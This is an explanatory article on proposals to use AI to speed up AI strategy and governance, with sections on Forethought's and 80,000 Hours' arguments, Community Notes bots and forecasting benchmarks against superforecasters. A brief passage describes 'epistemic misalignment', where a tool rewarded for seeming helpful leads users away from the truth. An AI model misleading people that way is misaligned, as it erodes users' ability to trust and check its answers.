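# Proposals to use AI to speed up AI strategy, governance and collective decision-making

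## Why people propose using AI to help govern AI

Since about 2024, researchers, foundations, AI companies and civic groups have proposed building AI systems that help people forecast, plan, check claims, negotiate and deliberate. Most of these proposals are based on the idea that AI changes faster than the institutions meant to govern it, and that those institutions might keep up better if they used some of the same technology.

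"Governance" here means the laws, treaties, company policies and technical standards that people use to steer how companies develop AI and how everyone else uses it. "Strategy" comes before these rules and means working out what is likely to happen, which outcomes to aim for, and who should do what in which order. For example, strategy includes working out whether two rival governments would both gain from slowing down, while governance includes deciding what their agreement should contain and how each could tell that the other was keeping it.

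Most of the proposed tools run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. For longer jobs, developers write a scaffold, which is ordinary software that breaks the job into steps, gives the model tools such as web search, and feeds the result of one step into the next. A forecasting scaffold might have the model list the information needed for the forecast, search for recent news on each item, and write several separate probability estimates, which the software then averages.

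### The pace problem

On 17 November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the state's new AI safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The next day Google released the language model Gemini 4 Neon (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). It was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

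Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. The legislature passed it that June and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but developers' duties do not begin until 1 January 2027, nearly 22 months after the bill was introduced. A successor was already under discussion before that date. It would require independent audits, give regulators more power to examine how companies develop their models, and possibly limit how much computing power those companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

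The contrast is real but a bit unfair. A count of releases is a poor measure of how much AI has changed. Neon scored 61 on the index that Artificial Analysis uses to compare models, a single point above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The bigger differences were practical: a task cost about 17% less and took about 21 minutes instead of 36. (Those matter to a regulator too, since price affects who can afford to run a model at scale.)

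A law can apply to new models without being rewritten each time. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the RAISE Act requires large developers to review their safety plans every year, publish a justification for any change within 30 days and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These duties carry over from one model to the next, but the assumptions about AI that lawmakers used to set the law's scope can become outdated. The act covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, that model may fall outside the law no matter how dangerous it is.

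Bargaining held up the act in Albany between June and December 2025, and ignorance of AI had little to do with the delay. Technology firms lobbied against the bill, Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with text modeled on California's law, and legislators resisted. The compromise kept the 72-hour deadline and a dedicated enforcement office, but dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Better forecasts would not have shortened these negotiations much. Some of the remaining delay was useful because companies need time to prepare for new duties, and a law passed in seven weeks would not necessarily be better.

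In 1980, David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, argued that people cannot easily predict what a technology will do until it is in wide use, and cannot easily change it after that. Fast progress shortens the time between those two points. The RAISE Act's sponsors expressed the same worry about timing in the New York State Senate announcement, where they warned that the window for dealing with severe risks "may close soon".

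In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. A bill introduced on the day of that forecast that moved as fast as the RAISE Act would not take effect until September 2028.

### Tools for finding out and tools for agreeing

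The New York case involved two difficulties. Lawmakers had to know enough about AI to write sensible legal duties, and people with opposed interests had to agree on a text. The proposed tools are of two kinds, one for each difficulty. Epistemic tools help people find out what is true or likely to happen. Coordination tools help people or groups with different interests reach and keep agreements.

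The division comes from Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the work of a research group that studies how humanity might get through the arrival of advanced AI, and which argues for building such tools early. Its epistemic examples are forecasting systems, fact-checking systems and AI help with hard moral and philosophical questions. Its coordination examples are automated negotiation, automated checking of treaties, and structured transparency, which means arrangements that reveal only the agreed facts about sensitive information and keep the rest hidden. (A further cluster aims at particular dangers, for example by screening for dangerous pathogens.)

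Better forecasts may not be enough for rivals to cooperate, because they also need a way to check on each other. Suppose two AI companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each would do worst of all if it slowed down alone. Even with a perfect forecast of where the race leads, they may well race anyway, because the forecast does not show either company what the other is doing in its data centres this week. Forethought makes the general point about treaties that sometimes only a lack of trust prevents an agreement every decision-maker would otherwise be happy with. An AI inspector that could look at secret material and report only whether a party had broken the rules might provide some of that trust.

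Conversely, parties with excellent processes for reaching agreements can still agree on something foolish if they all share a wrong belief about what AI will be able to do next year.

In practice, the line between epistemic tools and coordination tools is blurry. If rivals all trusted a forecasting system with a long, good record, it could bring their expectations closer together, which is already a form of coordination. An inspection system establishes a fact, but the parties want that fact only so that they can keep a deal. It is easiest to sort tools by purpose, which also affects how researchers can test them. Researchers can eventually check a forecast against events, but they have no similar test for an agreement. People with different interests may reasonably disagree about whether an agreement was good, and the strongest objections may come from people who had no part in negotiating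 it.

Forethought acknowledges a worse version of that last problem. Coordination tools could help a small clique gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats, or fix humanity's choices in place before people understand enough to choose well.

### Differential acceleration

Proponents argue that building more AI can help even if AI is advancing too fast, because the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed. Differential acceleration means speeding up chosen protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangers they are meant to address.

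Speeding up safeguards is different from speeding up all of AI. Suppose that AI models will be able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus in twelve months, but a screening system good enough to stop the amateur is fourteen months away. The world would be exposed for two months. If all of AI went twice as fast, the models would arrive in six months and the screening system in seven, so the danger would still come first. If only the screening system were sped up, by three months, it would be ready in month eleven, a month before the danger.

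A modest shift in timing can therefore matter if it means the screening system arrives before the danger rather than after it. When AI is moving quickly, a few months can also separate one level of capability from a much higher one. Forethought relies on both points. However, the example assumes that somebody knows in advance which danger is coming and roughly when, and that the people who need the screening system will adopt it when it arrives.

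These proposals grew out of differential technological development, which Bostrom (2002) proposed in *Existential Risks* as a way of handling technologies that could threaten humanity's survival. It means delaying harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the harmful ones. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, applied it to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A later, related idea is defensive acceleration, often shortened to def/acc. Its name echoes effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters want unrestricted technological progress. Supporters of defensive acceleration are also enthusiastic about building things, but want to focus on technologies that defend society.

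Differential acceleration keeps Bostrom's idea of speeding up beneficial technologies but drops his idea of slowing dangerous ones. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two reasons for preferring acceleration. First, slowing a technology creates conflict with everyone trying to build it, whereas almost everyone will welcome faster progress on something beneficial. Second, delay tends to require broad agreement, because a single developer can make a breakthrough and, if one investor backs away from a profitable line of work, another can step in. Someone who wants to build a protective tool can start without such agreement.

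The practical reason looks strong, but the claim about goodwill looks weaker, at least for coordination tools. Governments that want an arms treaty see a system for checking compliance as beneficial, while others may see it as a spying device. Forethought's own worry about cliques also makes it hard to believe that nearly everyone would support such tools.

People also disagree about how much to prioritize slowing AI development. Forethought supports it as part of a portfolio of approaches but rates it less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective applications. Lifland and colleagues call it incredibly urgent to pause frontier AI development or substantially "pace" it, ideally through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. These positions are partly compatible. Countries would need a way to check each other's compliance with an international pause, which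 coordination tools could provide, and a pause would give people more time to build the tools. But someone deciding how to use a year's money and staff still has to choose which approach to prioritize.

### A ladder of delegation

The tools also fall into six levels, according to how much of a decision people hand to a machine. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a set of short descriptions of tools that near-term AI could make possible, has an example for each level.

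| What the AI system does | What people still do | Example from Forethought's sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers information | Interpret it and decide what follows | Automated open-source intelligence, which assembles a picture of events from public material |
| Forecasts | Decide which outcomes matter and how to act | Probability estimates on demand, as good as those of the best human forecasters |
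| Proposes options | Choose one, or reject them all | Scenario planning that traces the likely results of different actions |
| Mediates | Accept, amend or refuse the draft | Fast facilitation, which brings out a group's points of agreement and dispute |
| Represents a person | Set instructions and limits, and perhaps approve the result | Automated negotiation on behalf of each party |
| Decides | Write the rules beforehand, and hear appeals if the rules allow any | A fast, cheap and neutral arbitrator of disputes |

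Real tools can give AI more than one role. In the negotiation sketch, AI systems represent each side, and a neutral AI system mediates between them and can draw on both sides' confidential information.

A tool's place on the ladder describes its official role, which can differ from its actual influence. If an official approves every recommendation without reading it, the tool is in effect making the decisions. The stakes also vary independently of the rung. An AI arbitrator in a small contract dispute is on the top rung, but it may matter far less than a forecast, four rungs lower, that persuades a president to act.

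The largest time savings probably come towards the top of the ladder, where people are less involved in each step. Forethought imagines automated negotiation finding complicated bargains in minutes. No minister could follow every offer at that speed, so human control would have to move to the instructions beforehand and the approval afterwards. On the lower rungs, people stay closer to each step, but they still need time to read, argue and vote.

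### Who makes the proposals, and what is left for people

Much of the vocabulary comes from researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They see the arrival of very capable AI as the deadline. Civic-technology groups, which build software for public consultation and participation, want to let thousands of people join a discussion that would otherwise involve a few dozen. They would want this even if AI were not advancing quickly.

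AI companies have the models, engineers and money to build tools for AI governance, but they also have a stake in the rules that others might use those tools to write. Governments could use nearly all of the proposed tools, since they read forecasts, sponsor public consultations and enter into treaties. Unlike research groups, they are accountable to citizens for the results.

All of these groups have to decide what role AI systems should have in which decisions, and what people must keep doing for the outcome still to count as theirs. Some argue that people keep control as long as they set the goals, can inspect the work and can take the job back, and that turning down capable help means some decisions come too late or rest on poor information. Others give more weight to gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over work that once needed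 them, with no single handover that looks like giving up control.

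## The 2025 proposal to build protective AI tools early

About seven months before Forethought published its plan for speeding up protective tools, it published Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which covers the epistemic half of the subject. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI takeover, and of human extinction, comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone with power wants either outcome, but he thinks many powerful people underestimate the danger. His estimate of the probability of takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

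This is a personal judgement unsupported by a model, and it assumes that better-informed people will act better, which is doubtful for rivals in a race. But it explains why someone worried about AI might work on forecasting systems and policy analysis.

The plan only works if developers can make AI better at understanding the world without making it equally better at everything else. Finnveden contrasts "understanding" (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) with "building" (coding, AI research, biological research, robotics). An engineer usually finds out quickly whether a device works, can often describe it with precise mathematics, and can improve one part at a time without political disputes. Someone predicting the effects of an export ban waits longer for a less clear answer, has to combine messy evidence from several fields, and must correct for their own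 political bias. Methods that improve such predictions may therefore help less with engineering. Finnveden acknowledges exceptions to all of these differences, and he only suspects that it would be good for AI to get better at understanding before it gets better at building.

Finnveden also worries that much of this work will stop mattering within a couple of years. Under what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", general methods that use more computing power tend to outperform systems with human expertise written into them. Companies also have huge incentives to make AI agents better at long tasks, so a small group adds little there. He looks for projects that avoid both problems. For example, AI systems could write forecasting questions in bulk and later look up the answers, which would yield more training data as computing power increases. Researchers could also test which kinds of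 argument lead people to the truth when they cannot easily check the answer.

One of his reasons for starting early is that people tend to expect a good method of finding the truth to support what they already believe. They may be willing to invest in it while they expect that, but may oppose it once it has contradicted them. A ministry that had agreed in advance how to test an AI forecaster would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome forecast.

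### Three clusters and four levers

Forethought's March 2025 proposal, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, is broader. Its three clusters of tools follow the steps of dealing with a threat: working out what is coming and what might help, agreeing on a course of action, and carrying it out. Epistemic tools help with the first step and coordination tools with the second.

The third cluster is "risk-targeted" tools. The main example is automating alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think automation could turn a problem that nobody could have solved in time into a question of how much computing power to use. This cluster also includes better information security, which shows how the clusters overlap. If thieves cannot copy a powerful model, fewer groups will have one, and the remaining developers may find it easier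 to agree to slow down.

An AI application has several ingredients, and the proposal describes four ways to improve them. It leaves out learning algorithms and, mostly, the basic design of models, because progress there speeds up every application. Suppose someone wants a tool that helps governments negotiate an agreement on AI.

Work on these tools could begin with data and evaluation. Useful data might include records of real negotiations, along with the working notes and conversations that rarely reach the public. Evaluation requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers can train a system automatically against a good score, which is how Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. A benchmark for negotiation would be harder to write, because the quality of a treaty is partly a matter of opinion, unlike the result of a Go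 game. It could also backfire, since Forethought notes that training for one score sometimes improves a model at other tasks. The best benchmark is therefore one that spills over least.

The second lever is scaffolds and other improvements to an existing model. These are quick to build, but the next generation of models may make them pointless. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this but argue that a short-lived boost is still worthwhile if it comes during a critical period or helps produce data that stays useful.

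The third lever is computing power. As AI systems take over more research and development, progress on any application will depend increasingly on how many of them work on it, and therefore on who decides how to use the data centres. The proposal recommends winning over the leaders of AI companies and governments before then. The fourth lever is removing barriers to using a tool that already works, such as a bad interface, weak privacy protection or a developer nobody trusts. These barriers may be the largest obstacle for the negotiation tool, since a foreign ministry would have to let the system read its bargaining position.

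Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say that people can generally use these levers unilaterally. That is right about data and scaffolds, since a small team can start collecting examples next week. But using someone else's computing power requires the owner's agreement, and adoption requires a willing user. Coordination tools require at least two willing users who distrust each other. So a group can start alone, but it will probably need other people's consent before its tool protects anyone.

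### When three months matter

The proposal depends heavily on timing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. They expect that the most obviously profitable applications could arrive only weeks or a few months sooner, and neglected ones many months or even years sooner.

Speeding up a protective tool by a few months can make it likely to arrive before the danger, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the tool's delay behind the danger follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2 months and a standard deviation of 6 months. The tool comes first if the delay is negative, which has a probability of Φ(−2/6), or 37%, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Speeding the tool up by three months moves the mean to −1 and raises the probability to Φ(1/6), or 57%.

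If the spread is 24 months, the same three-month speed-up only raises the chance that the tool comes first from 47% to 52%. When the two dates are close on average, the gain in probability is roughly 0.4 times the speed-up divided by the spread. If the tool is a year behind on average and the spread is 6 months, a three-month speed-up hardly changes its chance of coming first.

| Average delay | Spread | Tool first, no speed-up | Tool first, 3 months faster | Average exposure avoided |
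|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 37% | 57% | 1.6 months |
| 2 months | 24 months | 47% | 52% | 1.5 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2% | 7% | 2.9 months |

The last column shows how long the danger exists without the tool. The speed-up shortens this time in every row, and most in the row where it barely affects which comes first. When harm accumulates month by month, as with fraud, getting the tool three months earlier is useful under almost any forecast. But if the danger is a single irreversible event that happens as soon as it becomes possible, the tool helps only if it comes first, so a small speed-up is valuable mainly when the two dates were already close.

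The spread in the calculation is the uncertainty about the gap between the date the danger arrives and the date the tool does. It can be much narrower than the uncertainty about either date. If the danger and the tool both depend on the same generation of models, a slow year for AI delays them both. The 24-month row therefore isn't necessarily the realistic one, even though people are very uncertain about when AI will reach any given capability.

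A tool may also need to be finished some time before the danger arrives, because people need time to build other systems on top of a new capability, as Forethought notes in a footnote. If the negotiation tool has to arrive six months before the danger to be useful, then in the first row the speed-up raises its chance of arriving in time from 9% to 20%, so it would probably be too late either way.

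### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that companies will build these tools anyway. Investors pay for good forecasts, and two firms planning a merger might pay for a system that finds better terms. In its appendices, Forethought concedes that market forces could make a charitable investment insignificant, or that automation could later make the same work very cheap to repeat. It answers that the market may take a year or two to catch up, and that funders can choose tools with few paying customers.

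80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, makes much the same reply in its guide *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It expects companies to build AI forecasters for financial trading, but sees much less commercial pressure to build tools that predict other things or help people reason about ethics. It also warns that simply waiting could mean getting the tools only after the arrival of AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. As evidence that useful products can lag behind the technology, it cites COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived in late 2020 although researchers had proven the underlying mRNA technology in the mid-2000s. This example is weaker than it looks, because there was no COVID-19 to vaccinate against until the end of 2019.

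Forethought's April 2026 update, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, provides better evidence. In it, the group is "pretty confident" that developers could already make a number of epistemic applications highly useful, and observes that nobody has yet done so. The market had evidently left gaps for a year, and the people the proposal hoped to recruit had not filled them either. Some of the gaps may exist because few people want the tools. A funder who avoids competing with the market will tend to choose such tools, and the proposal then depends mostly on its fourth lever, adoption.

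The market objection also affects the size of the speed-up. If a company was about to release a similar tool, and the charitable project brings it forward by only one month, the chance in the first row of the table rises from 37% to 43%, rather than to 57%.

Rapid change in AI could also make the work irrelevant. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, made earlier generations of automatic translation software obsolete, and the same could happen to a carefully built scaffold. Forethought recommends either building for the near future, where the technology is easier to predict, or making things that stay useful across several kinds of AI system, with good datasets as its main example.

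A more worrying possibility is that protective tools also speed up the dangers. According to the appendices, a tool for something like automated negotiation would probably have very little effect on general AI progress, and could either speed it up or slow it down. Excitement about the tool may draw more money into AI, but building it takes talented people away from other AI work. 80,000 Hours adds that any extra hype is insignificant compared with the billions of dollars that companies already spend.

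That reply is convincing for negotiation and fact-checking, but less so for automated research. A system that can run alignment experiments is likely to be good at other AI experiments, and Forethought accepts that such work may meaningfully affect when powerful AI arrives. 80,000 Hours has a similar concern about forecasting, because a system that predicts well may also plan well. Both answer that the benefit of having the tool early could outweigh the harm. That is possible, but it has to be judged for each tool. In the first row of the table, bringing the tool forward by three months gives it a 57% chance of arriving before the danger, but this falls to 50% if the same work brings the danger forward by one month. Everyone also has a month less to prepare for everything else.

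People could also use the tools to do harm, either individually or as a small group seizing power. 80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation or failing to find a better deal, which the tools should correct. This seems plausible for most decisions, but it is less reassuring about rare cases where one group could do lasting damage. The guide cites the point by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that coordination among everyone can be good even if not every step towards more coordination is. It advises builders to weigh the misuse risks of each tool and to get help doing so.

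### Thirty per cent, or a few hundred people

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want "perhaps around 30%" of people who work on existential risk to focus on this now. They think it could easily make sense for more than half to work on related projects by the time the applications become very important. They give three reasons. First, AI systems will do a growing share of all important work, so a person who helps direct that work can have more effect than one who does technical research by hand. Second, few people have explored the area. Third, many people can build tools at once without getting in each other's way, whereas people in politics compete for a few important positions of influence.

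80,000 Hours would like to see "something like a few hundred" people in the field at this stage. It describes suitable people as entrepreneurial, thoughtful and comfortable with ambiguity. It rates the path as "sometimes recommended" and tells readers they might do even more good in one of its top priority areas. Zershaaneh, who announced the guide for 80,000 Hours, wrote that the organisation would be excited to see hundreds more people take this path but did not think it was a good option for everyone.

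Forethought's figure is a percentage of the people working on existential risk and 80,000 Hours' is a number of people, so the gap between them depends on how many people work on existential risk. If 1,000 do, Forethought's 30% is 300 people, and the two recommendations are nearly the same. If 5,000 do, it is 1,500. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its guide that Forethought is more optimistic, but they disagree more clearly about what to do under uncertainty. 80,000 Hours wants a small group to find out whether the work is promising before many others join, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the speed of AI progress makes joining early more valuable.

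Neither organisation bases its number on a calculation, and the two estimates are not fully independent, since the guide draws extensively on Forethought's article and thanks Vaintrob for her input. The case for a few hundred people looks stronger, mainly because the tools protect people only if they are used, and a small group is enough to find out which ones people will use. Moving towards the larger figure would make sense if several tools found serious users and the builders could not keep up.

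### What followed

In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, which funds projects and helps to launch new organisations, created the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* for people who wanted to build such tools. Forethought discloses that the foundation had already supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the proposal. The 12-week programme ran from 14 July to 3 October and offered each fellow a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 and space in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The foundation described it as between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows were to draw up plans, build prototypes and present them to possible funders at the end. The foundation offered some of them further support or help with founding an organisation.

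The foundation helped to fund a bot that writes Community Notes, which are corrections that users of X, formerly Twitter, can write for posts. Other users vote on which notes the platform shows. X began to accept notes written by AI in July 2025. In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung reports that his team's bot wrote the first AI note to win that vote, and that people saw its notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. He doubts that the team would have done the work without money from the foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. He also calls the bot "mediocre", and X was sending it only a very small fraction of eligible posts.

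Other builders followed quickly. *New R Street Study*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, covers 24 active AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all the notes X displayed, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. The AI-written share had risen from zero to a majority in about ten months.

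This is strong evidence that people will adopt an epistemic tool. It also fits the idea that small teams can build one, since Indicator describes the people behind the bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. The case is much weaker evidence that the foundation's money sped anything up. X made the decisive choice when it opened the programme, and without this bot another entrant might have had the first note a little later. Adoption was also unusually easy because Community Notes already had readers, voters and a place on the screen, all of which a forecasting system for a finance ministry would lack at first.

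The fellowship's longer-term effect is harder to judge. In a 2026 reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, someone involved in the programme wrote that several of the 2025 projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, and that the organisers were considering more fellowships but were unsure. The proposal also drew in at least one recruiter. *Expanding EA's AI builder community* describes how someone who had read Forethought's article several times decided to work full-time on finding people who can build prototypes quickly and improve them with users. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) This activity is modest compared with the proposal's call for 30% of a field to take up the work.

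Forethought followed up in February 2026 with a series of design sketches, which describe 19 technologies in five clusters: collective epistemics, "angels-on-the-shoulder", strategic awareness, coordination, and assurance and privacy. The series aims to help people imagine the tools and to encourage builders to develop them. Unlike the 2025 proposal, it leaves out automated alignment research and the other risk-targeted tools. It adds the "angels", which are personal aids such as a coach that asks probing questions or a program that warns its user before they do something they might regret. Such products may find customers more easily than a tool for checking treaty compliance would, though their connection to existential risk is less direct.

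### When AI systems do the building

The April 2026 update changes the plan more than the sketches do. In it, Forethought writes that the main obstacle two years earlier was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, a lack of serious development effort had become a bigger obstacle for many tools, and fellowships and new organisations can help supply that effort. But Forethought expects that as AI systems take over research and software development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The remaining difficulties will then be paying for computing power, getting people to trust the right tools, and telling whether a tool's answers are true.

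If that is right, the claim that people can act unilaterally weakens over time. A small group could build a useful scaffold in 2025, but an AI company, a government or a very rich foundation may later be able to build a better one in days. Forethought therefore advises people to persuade those with large budgets that epistemic tools are worth building. It also recommends starting early on collecting data that takes human time to produce, such as judgements about what a wise decision looks like or recordings of researchers' internal discussions, because more AI labour may not speed up this work much.

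Some tools' answers are harder to check than others'. Developers can compare a forecasting system's predictions with what happens, but they can't check conceptual or philosophical research this way. If they instead reward answers that people find helpful, they may produce a system that is good at sounding right. Forethought calls this "epistemic misalignment", where a powerful tool leads its users away from the truth without their noticing. Building such a tool sooner would make things worse.

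Early adoption could similarly keep a mediocre product in the lead after better ones appear, because people adopt tools they trust and tend to trust tools that many others have adopted. This is in tension with the advice to get early versions into use. Forethought replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first in any case, and that it would be worse if the people most worried about misplaced trust stayed out. That argument works for careful builders, but every builder is likely to think they are careful. Forethought also wants tools that outsiders can inspect, and suggests that organisations with public-spirited aims but little money concentrate on testing other people's tools and publishing the results. This could cost much less than building rival tools, and it would give richer developers a reason to make theirs trustworthy.

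## AI forecasting systems measured against expert forecasters

Outsiders have tested forecasting systems more thoroughly than most other epistemic tools. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from experts in the 1980s and found that specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group who did much better, and called them superforecasters.

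### From a vague question to a probability

Suppose a minister asks whether China will catch up with the United States in AI. Nobody can score an answer until someone defines "catching up" and sets a date. The question "Will a Chinese company's model hold first place on this public index on 31 December 2027?" can be scored because it has a date, a source and two possible outcomes. But it leaves out most of what the minister cares about, such as chips and military uses, so a careful forecaster would write several versions.

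The forecaster then looks for a base rate, which is how often something similar has happened before. If Chinese models had led the index in 2 of the past 40 months, 5% would be a sensible starting point, and recent news might justify adjusting it. Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, prompts its own bots to work in roughly this way. Before giving a probability, the bots have to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time.

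More elaborate systems add searches and extra models to this core. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes the pipeline used by the company Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, fetches current web pages and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. Several language models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in the version described) each make a forecast, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final number.

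Cassi also compares its forecast with the market price if the question comes from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price of a bet works as a probability. If the two are far apart, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

Elon Musk's company xAI used a much simpler method. It gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model web search and a tool for running code, then averaged eight of its forecasts. In early 2026, this tied with Cassi's system. Scaffolds still seem to help. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

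### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Under this rule, forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. One who says 100% will average a worse score of 0.30, because the forecast will be completely wrong three times in ten.

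Squaring also partly explains why averaging forecasts helps. Suppose one model says 60%, another says 90%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Averaging the forecasts gives 75%, which scores about 0.063. The averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the separate scores, although it can score worse than the best model in the group.

A raw Brier score is a poor measure of skill unless everyone answers the same questions, because an average forecaster will score very well on easy ones. This problem causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the comparisons below.

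### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a live test called ForecastBench. Every two weeks, AI systems answer 500 yes-or-no questions about events that have not happened yet. Half are dataset questions and half are market questions, and the two halves count equally toward a system's score. Software writes the dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics, stock prices and records of political violence. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a particular 30-day period. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of September 2025.

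If forecasting questions are only about the future, a model can't have seen the answers in training. Several earlier claims that AI had matched expert forecasters relied on backtests, in which the model "predicts" events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions these results because the answer can leak to the model, for example through an article that a search engine has misdated.

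*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the best AI model on ForecastBench in October 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower scores are better). The best models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued linearly, the best model would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

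AI likely reached parity slightly earlier than the trend line had projected. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the overall scores of systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were not statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters'. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. For the others it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are too high to show that the superforecasters were better, but the systems could still be slightly worse.

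AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. Software is good at looking up a data series and working out how often it rises, so these results are less impressive than they sound. Market questions more often call for judgement about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on them.

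Harford reports that by October the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8 on the institute's accuracy index, while superforecasters scored 68.9 and ordinary people averaged 62.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always says 50% would score 50. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to each of a list of events that all then happened.

### FutureEval

Metaculus runs the other main comparison, FutureEval. It pays ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", to answer some of the same questions as the bots over the same months, and hides their forecasts so no bot can copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of those. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, then compared those bots' combined forecast with the Pros' combined forecast.

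Metaculus uses a logarithmic score here instead of the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into a more familiar form.

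| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | If the Pros gave the true outcome 80%, the bots gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 80% |

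The bots improved unevenly, with their two worst seasons coming just before the near-tie. The Pros did not compete for the rest of 2025, so nobody knows when in those months the gap narrowed. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) appeared in September with the spring result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) followed on 1 December.

The summer p-value of 0.935 gives little evidence of a difference between the bots and the experts, but it doesn't show that they tied. The interval in the table's last row, calculated from this p-value, is wider than the spring interval, and the bots could be several points behind or ahead. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is far too small to count as progress.

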